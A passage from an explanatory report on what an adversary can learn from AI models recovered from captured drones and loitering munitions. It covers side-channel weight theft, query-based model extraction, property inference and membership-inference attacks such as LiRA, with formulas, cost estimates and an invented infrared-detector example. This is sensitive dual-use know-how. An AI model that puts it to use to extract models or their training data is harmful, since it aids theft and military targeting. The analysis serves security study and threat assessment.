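Several of the same researchers later attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits designed for the large matrix multiplications in newer networks. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. A Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so they got more from each recording by predicting the total number of bits that would change across all 16 results. They also combined several moments in each recording at which the chip reused the same weight. In one example, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 recordings.

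The paper contrasts its average of 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight with the "millions" that BarraCUDA required. BarraCUDA did need millions on the older Jetson Nano, but it averaged about 300,000 on the Orin Nano. The improvement on the Orin Nano is therefore smaller than the paper's comparison suggests, although the chip ran faster in the newer test, which makes measurement harder.

The main obstacles remain in *Kraken*. The attackers still set three of every four inputs to zero, and they describe recovering all the layers of a network as "a challenging problem", largely because of the computing it would take. They also detected signals related to a language model's weights from a desktop graphics card one metre away, through glass. They do not consider that attack practical yet, and a captor who can open the case has little need to measure from a distance.

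### How long would a whole detector take?

A drone might plausibly carry YOLOv8m, a medium-sized object detector, which has 25.9 million parameters according to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv8*. If each weight took 5 minutes, as on the Orin Nano, recovering them one after another would take

25.9 million × 5 minutes = 129.5 million minutes ≈ 246 years.

Recovering the weights would take about 90 days with the work split evenly among 1,000 machines. A state could afford that many, since BarraCUDA tested its analysis software on a gaming card. Shrinking a network to fit a cheaper drone also makes its weights quicker to steal. The same machines would need just over eight days for the newer YOLO26n, which has 2.4 million parameters.

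This estimate treats all weights as equally easy to recover, which is badly wrong for INT8. In the BarraCUDA experiments, going from 256 candidates to about 35,000 added only a minute per weight, but a group of four INT8 weights has 4.3 billion candidates, another 120,000 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, each group would take more than a year, and the whole detector would take thousands of years even on 1,000 machines. The 90-day figure therefore assumes that the captor can produce the necessary zeros in every layer, which nobody has demonstrated. The estimate is more realistic for an FP16 detector, which would take about 108 days at 6 minutes per weight.

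Even then, the machines could not all start at once, because each guess within a kernel depends on the weights before it, and the captors can't calculate the inputs to a deeper layer until they have recovered the earlier layers. A kernel with 2,304 weights (a 3-by-3 grid across 256 channels) would take eight days at 5 minutes per weight, and a detector has dozens of layers. The software allows the captors to speed this up by dividing the recordings for each weight among several machines, but they would then need more machines.

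The estimate also leaves out the recordings. On the Jetson Nano, each recording contained 400,000 measurements for the first layer alone, so 20 million recordings would contain 8 trillion measurements, and deeper layers would add more. And the estimate assumes that every guess is right, but one undetected error would spoil the running total for the weights that follow.

Some of the omitted factors would help the captor. Better methods may need fewer recordings, which would also shorten the calculation. If the developer adapted a public detector and left most of its weights unchanged, the captor could download the public weights and recover only the ones that changed. Horvath and colleagues note in *Kraken* that some common methods of adapting a model change only a small fraction of the weights. But for a large detector trained from scratch, recovering the weights from emissions is still a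 research project that may not succeed, and a captor would do better to look first for a readable file or an encryption key.

### Copying a model through its answers

Query-based extraction began with models that companies offered over the internet. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that some simple models give away their exact parameters through the scores they return. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias b and converts the result into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can reverse the last step:

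log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

Each query gives one such equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

Deep networks are much harder to solve, so attackers usually collect the model's outputs for many inputs and train another network to reproduce them. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues compared this approach with recovering the weights directly, and direct recovery can give a more faithful copy. The same year, Carlini and colleagues adapted a technique from code-breaking. Many networks use neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. When one of these neurons switches on, the slope of the network's output changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights. An attacker who finds these switching points can recover the weights up to a scaling factor, and then work out their signs. Carlini's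 group recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters with roughly three million queries.

In 2024 Carlini and another group of colleagues extended the method to models that return only a label. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the complete extraction of deeper networks. A military detector is still a difficult target, because image detectors mostly use convolutions. According to an abstract posted in November 2024 by IACR (2024), the international association of cryptology researchers, such attacks worked only on fully connected networks, in which every node feeds every node in the next layer. The abstract also describes a way around this limit on embedded devices, using a side channel to split the network into simpler parts and then solving each one. A captor who has the hardware could therefore combine the side channel with the extraction attack.

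The exact methods also require precise inputs and, in most versions, precise scores. Someone who can only hold pictures in front of a camera can't control the image noise or the exact value of each pixel. For a detector of realistic size, an attacker would in practice get a model that imitates the original, not its exact weights.

Querying the system becomes the main route when a customer can run an exported system but cannot open it, either because the contract forbids it or because breaking the seal would erase the encryption keys. If the system has a training mode that accepts recorded video, the customer can query it without driving any vehicles past the sensor. At 30 frames a second, it would produce about 2.6 million answers a day, although many frames would be nearly identical.

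The customer could improve the imitation by working out the model's architecture from outside the case. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed architectures from radio emissions up to 6 metres away, including through walls. They identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%, and found that attacks designed on the reconstructed network worked better against the original. An antenna beside the case would leave no trace for the seller's inspectors to find. But the tests used five powerful consumer graphics cards. A Jetson uses far less power, so its signal may not carry as far.

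An imitation also depends on which objects the customer tests. If the customer never shows the system a particular missile launcher, the customer cannot tell from the recorded answers whether that launcher is on the target list. The imitation is trained on the customer's own images, so its weights hold much less information about the seller's secret training data than the original weights do.

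## What does a recovered model reveal about its sensor and its target list?

A captor with a copy of a model can read some facts about it within minutes, because the software that runs the network needs them. To learn what the model recognises and under what conditions, the captor has to run it on chosen images and record the outputs. Facts about the training set as a whole are the hardest to get, and researchers have mostly tested ways of inferring them on faces, census forms and X-rays rather than military data.

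### What the files show

The fixed shape of a recovered model's input layer is a loose guide to its camera. An input of 1 × 512 × 640 means the model takes single-channel images 512 pixels high and 640 wide, a common format for thermal cameras. Three channels usually mean colour. The guide is loose because developers often shrink, crop or pad images first. An input of 640 × 640, for example, is the default for many YOLO models and probably reflects only the developer's choice of software.

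The scaling constants can indicate the sensor's range of values. A program that divides every pixel by 255 was written for 8-bit images, while a divisor of 16,383 suggests the 14-bit output of a raw thermal camera. The normalisation averages often reveal very little, because many developers reuse the published values of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from ImageNet, a large public collection of colour photographs.

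Three input channels don't rule out a thermal camera either. Developers often copy a single thermal channel into all three so they can start from a public network trained on colour pictures. The captor may be able to detect this in the first layer. Because the three copies always hold the same values, training changes the weights for each channel by equal amounts, so the differences between the red, green and blue weights stay much as they were in the public network.

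A captor who has the camera can learn more from its data sheet than from any of these numbers. The model is more useful evidence about the sensor when a crash has destroyed the camera, or when the training images came from a different sensor.

For each candidate box, a typical detector outputs four numbers for position and one score per class, so 16 numbers per box usually means 12 classes. *Detecting Adversary Military Assets on Autonomous Edge Devices using Deep Learning* (2025), a student project at George Washington University, gives a public example of a target library. The project trained a medium-sized YOLOv8 on images of modern Russian tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano.

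Removing the class names also hides which classes the weapon should attack and which it should avoid, unless the mission program contains that rule. The order of the outputs may still hint at the names, because some training tools number classes alphabetically.

A customer who can only query a sealed export system may still learn something about its sensor and target list. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* showed that a sequence of queries can expose a network's architecture, its training procedure and attributes of its training data.

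### What running the model shows

The captor can name an unlabelled output by running pictures of known objects through the network and noting which score rises. This is easier because many of the targets are probably the captor's own vehicles. If the weapon is radar-guided, the captor may not need a radar, because it could simulate the images. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) describes an adversary who uses knowledge of its own vehicles to simulate images from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path. The paper is about fooling recognition systems, but the same simulated images could help name their outputs.

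Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, measured how well this kind of matching works on civilian models. They ran 4,000 everyday photographs through each model and recorded how strongly each output responded to each one. Two outputs that recognise the same object should respond to the same photographs, even if they belong to different models. The group compared outputs from models that users had uploaded to a public repository with a library of 1,500 models whose classes were known. The closest match was correct 40.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 57.8% when the test photographs came from ImageNet, the source of the library's training images, and fell to 1.3% when crude computer-generated patterns replaced the photographs.

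Kahana and colleagues could also search for an output by typing the name of an object. The top result was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random choice. They warn that everyday photographs would probably not work for very different subjects, such as medical images. Infrared pictures of armoured vehicles are also very different from everyday photographs, but an army can take its own to use instead.

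The captor may not need to run the model. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) describes a program that examines the weights and picks the most likely training class from a list. On classes absent from the program's own training data, it was right nearly 90% of the time with 30 to choose from and 50% with 150. The captor would have to supply the list and train the program on a large collection of similar models.

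Once the captor knows what an output stands for, they can gradually change the test images to see when recognition fails. They can shrink, blur or rotate a vehicle, add noise, or replace a long-wave infrared image with a mid-wave one. If the simulated flights that a Russian designer described for the Hornet took place, they could have served the same purpose.

Shrinking the vehicle gives an estimate of the range at which the weapon can recognise it. A vehicle of length L at distance R covers about

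n = L / (R · β)

pixels, where β is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians. If recognition fails below 12 pixels, the vehicle is 7 metres long and β is 0.0005, then R is 7 / (12 × 0.0005), or about 1,170 metres.

Feeding pictures straight into a recovered network reveals the network's limits, which may differ from the camera's. The camera's design fixes its resolution, waveband and noise, and this test bypasses all three. If the network fails to recognize vehicles smaller than 12 pixels, for example, the training set may have had none that small, the developer may have discarded them, or the architecture may handle them badly. The network may also tolerate conditions that no real training image contained, since developers routinely rotate, blur and darken their images to make a model more robust. The weapon works only where the camera can supply an image good enough for the network.

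Differences between classes are more informative, because all the classes in a detector share one camera and one architecture. If the network performs much worse on one class than on the others under some condition, the developer probably had few pictures of that class under that condition.

Even so, some conditions are easier than others for any network. A vehicle with a hot engine stands out in infrared even if the developer had few such images to train on. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, tested the simple rule that a model was probably trained on whichever kind of data it handles best. On models trained on US census records, the rule did no better than a coin toss at distinguishing training data that was 38% women from data that was 65% women. It worked better after they trained their own models on each kind of data to learn what difference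 in accuracy to expect.

### Property inference

Property inference is the attempt to learn a fact about the training set as a whole. Researchers usually study it as a guessing game. A trainer builds a model from one of two datasets, for example one in which 20% of the pictures show snow and one in which 50% do. The attacker receives the model and has to guess which dataset the trainer used. In another version, which *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) calls a property existence attack, the lower share is zero, so the attacker has to guess whether the training set contained any such pictures.

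Property inference reveals general facts about a model's training data. In a military model, such a fact may be secret, for example that an air force has extensive night-time infrared footage of a country it has never admitted flying over. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant threat to privacy because it doesn't reveal facts about a particular person, which may be right for hospital patients.

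Ateniese, Felici and colleagues introduced the attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They were worried about trade secrets, and asked whether a company could sell a trained classifier, in hardware or software, without revealing what made its training data good. They trained many classifiers on datasets with and without a chosen property, then trained another program, a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups of classifiers apart from their internal numbers.

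They first used the meta-classifier on speech recognisers built from 11,137 public recordings, to find out whether all the training speakers had Indian accents. At first, 75% of its "Indian" predictions were correct, rising to 95% when they used only the five speech sounds that differed most between accents. They then trained 70 classifiers of internet traffic, half on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half on web traffic that included no traffic to it. The meta-classifier identified 93% of the classifiers trained on Google traffic, and 95% of its "Google" predictions were correct.

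Both tests were easier than the same attack on a modern detector would be. The traffic classifiers were support vector machines, which store some of their training records, so the meta-classifier's input included actual traffic data. The researchers also chose strongly biased training sets, and acknowledged that a commercial product would be unlikely to use such sets.

Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, extended the attack to deep neural networks. One difficulty is that the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so two equivalent networks can look completely different to a meta-classifier. Of the three approaches Ganju tried, treating each layer as an unordered set worked better than sorting the neurons or treating the network as a graph.

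This method had a published accuracy of 97% at distinguishing a census model trained on data with 38% women from one trained on data with 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced the result, then repeated the experiment with separate data for the attacker and the trainer, and with training sets of the same size and mix of labels. Accuracy fell to 62%, apparently because the original meta-classifier had picked up on other differences between the datasets. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% for a more extreme contrast, between training sets with 0% and 87% white people.

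Accuracy alone is misleading, because some pairs of datasets are much easier to tell apart than others. Suri and Evans therefore ask how many training records an attacker would have to draw at random to do equally well. If the two possible shares are α₀ and α₁, with α₀ the larger, and the attack is right with probability ω, the number is

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(α₁/α₀, (1 − α₀)/(1 − α₁)))

For an attack that distinguishes a 50% share from a 20% share with 89.6% accuracy, the numerator is log(0.373) and the denominator is log(0.625), so n is about 2.1. The attacker has learned roughly as much about the share as they would from looking at two random training pictures. Most of the attacks in the experiments leaked less.

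A network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands was the exception among the image models. Suri and Evans trained a meta-classifier to estimate the share of girls in the network's training data directly. The typical error was about 3 percentage points, as accurate as an estimate made by looking at 269 training records. The typical error was about 17 points when estimating the share of women in a smile detector's training set.

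*Dissecting Distribution Inference*, a follow-up by Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), found that an attacker often does better by ignoring the weights. The attacker trains 50 comparison models on each candidate dataset, runs them and the target model on the same inputs, and checks which group's scores are closer to the target's. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of a meta-classifier that reads the weights, when the share in question was either 50% or 20%.

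| What the model did | Share in question | Using its scores | Using its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected smiles | Women | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Detected open mouths | People with wavy hair | 56.8% | 92.0% |
| Estimated age from hand X-rays | Girls | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Predicted surgical procedures from hospital records | Women | 89.3% | 50.0% |

A captor with the weights can use both methods, so is never worse off for having the weights. But the results vary in ways nobody can yet predict. Suri and colleagues found no clear relation between how much a property leaked and how closely it was linked to the model's task, though wavy hair, the property with almost no link to the task, leaked least through the scores.

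The attacks were also less accurate when the attacker knew less. Against the smile detector, the attack's accuracy averaged 85.3% over a range of possible shares. It fell to 77.8% when the attacker saw only the final label instead of the scores, and to 71.0% when the attacker's comparison models relied on a public face-recognition network while the target was trained from scratch. A captor who has read the architecture from the device would avoid much of the second drop.

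Comparison data is harder for a captor to obtain than computing power. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that researchers have consistently complained about the computing needed to train so many models, but a state can buy it, and Suri and colleagues found that five models per dataset were often enough. To test whether a detector's training pictures were mostly taken in winter, however, the captor needs labelled infrared pictures of the same types of vehicle in both winter and summer, and each new question may require collecting more data.

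Recent work has turned to language models, where the attack is simpler. According to *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), the attacker can use the model to generate many samples of text and count how many have the property. A detector produces only boxes and scores, so the attacker has no comparable samples to count.

### Radar, infrared and radio models

None of these experiments used military sensor data, and there appears to be no published study of property inference on SAR images. The SAR papers that Majumder (2025) lists in a set of slides on attacks against radar recognition are about noise and deliberate disturbances that make a recogniser fail. The property-inference studies described above didn't use infrared images either.

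The closest work on radio signals is *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2020), which describes an attack on a classifier that recognises individual transmitters by small peculiarities in their signals. The attacker listened to the same transmissions as the classifier, built an imitation of it, and worked out which signals had been in the original's training data, with a success rate above 88% in some conditions. Shi and colleagues point out that this could also expose information about the devices and radio channels behind the training data. For a military system, it might reveal which enemy radars had been recorded.

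Property inference could be easier on models trained on SAR images than on models trained on faces. The radar image of a vehicle changes sharply with the angle of view, so a recogniser trained at one angle may do noticeably worse at another, and a captor could look for that drop to infer the training angle. But some developers train on simulated radar images, in which case the drop would reflect the simulator's settings.

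### An infrared detector with 12 unnamed classes

Suppose, as an invented example, that an army recovers an infrared vehicle detector from a loitering munition, with its architecture intact but no class names. The army takes 200 thermal pictures of each of 40 vehicle types, 8,000 in all. Collecting the pictures might take months, but the detector processes them in under five minutes at 30 pictures a second. The army then varies the size and angle of the vehicles in the pictures.

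| Conclusion | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The network takes 640 × 512 single-channel images with 14-bit values | Input shape and scaling constant | Read |
| It has 12 classes | Size of the output layer | Read |
| The munition used a thermal camera | The image format, and higher scores for vehicles with warm engines | Inferred |
| Outputs 1 to 9 are nine of the army's own vehicle types | Each responds to one type and hardly at all to the rest | Inferred |
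| Output 10 is trucks in general | It responds to six different models of truck | Inferred |
| Output 11 is a troop carrier that only the munition's owner uses | It responds to a captured example | Inferred |
| The munition avoids that troop carrier | The owner has no reason to attack it | Guessed |
| Output 12 is the army's new rocket launcher | It responds to nothing in the collection, which lacks the launcher | Guessed |
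| The training pictures of the radar vehicle, output 9, came mostly from overhead | The detector misses it from the side | Inferred |
| An aircraft took those pictures | The detector needs a large, detailed image of the vehicle | Guessed |
| Most of the training set was computer-generated | A property-inference attack points that way | Guessed |

The conclusion about the radar depends on comparing it with the other vehicles, which the detector recognises down to 12 pixels. It needs 40 pixels for the radar, although they are all 7 metres long. At 40 pixels, each pixel covers about 17 centimetres. Publicly known thermal satellites produce much coarser images, so an aircraft or a drone is more likely, but the developer could also have used a computer model of the radar. Another possibility is that the radar is simply hard to recognise from the side. To check, the army could train its own detector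 on an equal number of pictures from every angle and see whether it also recognises the radar poorly from the side.

The army can act on this without knowing who took the pictures. A munition that approaches at a shallow angle will probably miss the radar, so the crew should give priority to hiding the radar from above.

The last row remains a guess even if the attack is fairly good. Suppose it was right 80% of the time in the army's own trials, and the army had thought there was a one-in-ten chance that most of the pictures were computer-generated. After the attack points that way, the probability is

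(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

The army is most likely to misinterpret output 12, which it may assume represents its launcher because the launcher is new and secret. The output could equally represent a civilian bus that the munition should avoid, or another country's vehicle. The army can photograph the launcher in infrared and see whether the output responds, which would settle the question in an afternoon. It could also synthesise an image that activates the output, though the result may be hard to interpret.

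### Does the target library reveal intelligence priorities?

If the launcher does turn out to be output 12, the army will want to know what it can infer about the enemy's plans. A target library is sometimes a list of what the enemy most wants to find. Ukrainian experts reportedly found propane tanks among the Molniya's targets, which matched a run of strikes on petrol stations, though the strikes had already revealed that priority.

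If a model has no separate class for a vehicle, that is weak evidence that the enemy does not care about it. The enemy may have had too few pictures to train on, or may have put the vehicle in a separate model for another weapon. A small detector on a cheap drone may have a short list because extra classes made it less accurate. The vehicle may also be on the list under a broader name, as with the six trucks that share output 10.

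The presence of a class is better evidence of its priority than its absence. Suppose a developer includes 60% of the vehicle types that commanders rate as high priority and 10% of the low-priority types. The developer leaves out the other high-priority types because it lacks data on them or another model covers them. If there are equal numbers of high- and low-priority types, a type on the list has an 86% chance of being high priority, while a type not on the list has a 69% chance of being low priority.

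How much a class reveals also depends on the kind of vehicle. A tank class reveals little, because almost anyone building a detector for a land war would include tanks, and pictures of them are easy to find. A class for a rare jamming vehicle with hardly any public photographs suggests that someone went to considerable trouble to get the data. Separate classes for two nearly identical launcher variants suggest the same, since a weapon meant to attack both would not need to tell them apart.

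An army that repeatedly captures the same type of munition can also compare versions. If the spring model has 12 classes and the autumn model adds a vehicle as a thirteenth, the enemy has either become interested in that vehicle or finally obtained pictures of one it already wanted to target. Either way, the vehicle's crews now face a munition that can recognise it.

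## Can an adversary tell whether a given image was used in training?

An adversary who has both the model and the image can sometimes tell, but published tests on well-trained models confidently identify only a small share of the training images. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried this kind of test, called membership inference, on models that commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's had trained, using data that included hospital discharge records. In the earlier example of a leaked launcher photograph, the defence ministry would run this test on the captured drone.

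Training reduces the loss on the training images, so the finished network is usually more confident about them than it would have been if it hadn't trained on them. The difference is tiny for a typical picture of a tank, because the network learned the same thing from thousands of similar pictures. It can be large for an odd picture, such as a tank lying on its side in a ditch, because the network may have had to memorise it.

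The simplest attack calls an image a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on a network trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes, with another 25,000 held back. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which should have been the safest guesses, it was right only 48% of the time. Many of those photographs were so easy that the network would have recognised them without training on them. The attack was much better at ruling images out, as the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

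### The likelihood-ratio test

To distinguish images the model trained on from images that are just easy to classify, the attacker has to know how confident a model would be about the same image if it had never trained on it. Carlini's group built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which estimates this by experiment.

1. The attacker trains many comparison models, which the literature calls shadow or reference models. Each one trains on a random half of a pool of similar images. With 256 models, 128 have trained on the candidate image and 128 have not.
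2. The attacker runs the candidate through every comparison model and notes p, the model's confidence in the correct class. The attacker converts it to φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve and the raw confidences do not.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the image, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the models that did not, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.
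4. The attacker runs the candidate through the captured model, which gives φ_obs, and works out how much better the first curve explains that value than the second:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at φ_obs. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the image a member. A higher threshold results in fewer false alarms but more missed members.

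Suppose a captured model is 99% confident that each of two photographs shows a launcher, so φ_obs, the log-odds of that confidence, is about 4.6 for both.

| | Unusual photograph | Easy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ of models that trained on it | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average φ of models that did not | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Λ, if every variance is 1 | About 120 | About 0.9 |

The same confidence is strong evidence of membership for the unusual photograph and almost no evidence either way for the easy one.

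The attacker can use one set of comparison models to test any number of candidate images from the pool. The CIFAR-10 networks took six minutes each to train, so 256 of them would take about 26 hours on one machine. Detectors take longer, but a state could afford to train them. The attacker can also test mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, since developers often train on such copies. Testing these copies raised the share of training images that LiRA identified from 5.6% to 8.4%, at one false alarm per thousand images not used in training.

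The comparison models work best if they resemble the target. Using a different but related architecture did little harm, reducing the share of training images identified from 5% to 4% in one test. A wrong guess about how the developer had flipped, shifted or masked the training images mattered more, and a captor can't read that from the weights. The attack also weakened when the comparison models were trained on images from another source. A captor that trained them on pictures of its own vehicles, taken with its own infrared camera, would have this problem.

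### Accuracy, false alarms and base rates

Average accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed member as equally bad, and it doesn't measure whether an attacker can tell which guesses are right. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

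The same gap appeared in the real results. LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, not much above the simple loss attack's 59.4%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the training images and the loss attack found none. For this reason, researchers now usually report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of training records an attack identifies when its false alarms stay at a stated level.

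Even an attack with a very low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few of the images tested were used in training. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 images with an attack that has a 10% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Members among the 10,000 | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 10 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 99% |

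Most laboratory tests resemble the second row, because the researchers choose candidate images so that half were used in training. An army searching a large archive is more likely to face the situation in the first row.

The ministry with the launcher photograph is testing only one image, so the base rate is its own prior estimate of the chance that the picture leaked. A hit multiplies the odds of a leak by 10% / 0.1% = 100. A ministry that started at 1% would then put the chance at about 50%, which is enough to start an investigation but not to convict one of the twelve officials. A miss barely changes the estimate, because the attack misses 90% of members. A ministry that started at 50% would still be at 47%.

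These figures also depend on the attacker setting the threshold correctly. The model's owner can do this by using the known members, so the method suits audits. A captor has to set the threshold on the comparison models and hope that it also works on the captured one. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, with wide variation between networks. When 1% of the candidates were members, an average of 67% of the hits were correct. They also found that the set of images LiRA flagged changed considerably when they repeated the procedure with new random choices, so a careful captor would repeat the test before acting on a hit.

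### How much real models give away

The results depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. The table gives the true-positive rates that Jebreel and colleagues measured for LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold set in the attacker's favour. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and only 600 pictures of each.

| Images | Original LiRA training recipe | Stronger measures against overfitting | The same, starting from a pretrained network |
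|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.3% | – | 0.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so the attack revealed almost nothing about which images the traffic-sign networks had trained on. The networks recognised new signs nearly as well as the ones in their training data. A competent military developer has reason to aim for the same, because a detector must work on pictures it hasn't seen before. But the developer may have just a few dozen pictures of a rare radar, which makes overfitting hard to avoid.

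Some images are also easier to detect than others, which an average rate doesn't show. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 pictures from other sources to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and found the added pictures easier to detect than the originals. Deliberately mislabelled pictures were easier still. In a military training set, the unusual images might be a few pictures from a secret sensor among thousands from ordinary drones. The images the owner most wants to protect could therefore be more exposed than the average rate suggests, though nobody seems to have measured this on military data.

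The nearest published figures come from aerial photographs. Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, trained networks to classify scenes in two public collections. With only 31 comparison models, LiRA identified 8.7% of the training images in one collection and 7.1% in the other, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Attacks that used only the network's confidence found almost none. The collections are small, with 2,100 and 10,000 images, though a specialised military dataset may well be no bigger. In the smaller collection, each network was tested on fewer than 1,500 images not used in its training, so a 0.1% rate means roughly one false alarm, and a single odd image could shift the result.

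A detector returns boxes around objects instead of one score for the whole image, so LiRA does not apply to it directly. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew the predicted boxes on a blank canvas and trained a second network to judge from the drawing whether the image had been used in training. They reported success against both main families of detector, which find and label objects in either one pass or two. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that networks that label every pixel can be considerably more vulnerable than classifiers under some assumptions about the attacker. Detectors might also leak more than classifiers, because they too give an attacker many outputs to examine for each image. None of the percentages above comes from a detector, so they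 may not hold for detectors.

All of this concerns models that nobody has sabotaged. Malicious training software, which the Sandia researchers warned about in 2019, makes membership inference far easier. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that attacks on uncorrupted models found an average of 13% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 99.99% on models that the attacker had corrupted in advance.

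### Newer attacks

Researchers still compare new attacks mainly against LiRA, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). Most of LiRA's successors try to use fewer comparison models or to extract more information from them.

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed RMIA, which compares the candidate x with many ordinary images z that were not in the training set. For each pair it calculates

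LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x|θ) is the captured model's confidence in the correct class for x, and Pr(x) is the average confidence of the comparison models. The top half of the formula measures how much more confident the captured model is about x than the comparison models are on average, and the bottom half does the same for z. The attack's score is the share of ordinary images for which LR is at least γ, a number the attacker sets at 1 or above. If the score is high enough, the attacker concludes that x was used in training.

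RMIA's advantage over LiRA is greatest when the attacker can train only a few comparison models. With one comparison model on CIFAR-100, RMIA found 2.1% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while LiRA found 0.5%. With 254 comparison models, LiRA found nearly as many as RMIA (10.9% versus 11.4%). RMIA also held up better when the comparison models were trained on a different dataset, so a captor could use existing models, including any public model the developer started from.

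*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported some of the highest true-positive rates so far. The cascading attack runs LiRA once, selects the images classified with the most confidence, and trains new comparison models on data that includes the likely members and leaves out the likely non-members. The new models resemble the target more closely, which makes the remaining images easier to classify. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the true-positive rate from 37.6% to 45.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.5% to 9.7% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 attack took 71 hours on eight data-centre processors, compared with 10 hours for LiRA.

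The cascade needs a pool containing many members (images used in training), so it would do little for a ministry with one photograph. The group's other attack is designed for cases where the comparison models must be trained before the candidate image is available. It uses similar images as stand-ins for the candidate, and it found 11.5% of members on CIFAR-100 and 3.3% on CIFAR-10. A captor usually has time to train new comparison models for each photograph.

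### Do the weights help?

All the attacks described so far use only the model's outputs, and theorists disagree about whether having the weights would help. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible attack under a few assumptions about the distribution of the weights. It depended only on the loss, so an attacker without the weights could do as well as one who had them. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this conclusion fails for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, and that the best attack on such models requires the weights.

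In practice the benefit depends on what else the attacker knows. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, built an attack that needs the weights and a pool of candidate images but no comparison models. It relies on a theoretical result that, after long training, a network's weights θ come close to a weighted sum over the training images:

θ ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …

Each g is a gradient calculated from the weights and one image. It shows how to change the weights so that the network favours the image's correct class more strongly. The attack calculates g for every candidate image, then looks for the coefficients λ that make the weighted sum of these gradients as close as possible to the network's weights. Training images should get large coefficients and other images small ones.

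The group tested the attack on CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10. When the attacker did not know the training settings, where all the candidate images came from or what share of them were members, the attack found 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.3% for LiRA. When the attacker knew all three, LiRA found 7.6% and the attack found 3.7%. A captor's position is closer to the first case. The attack works best when the candidate pool contains the whole training set, which an enemy seldom has, but the group found it competitive even when the pool held only 10% of the training images.

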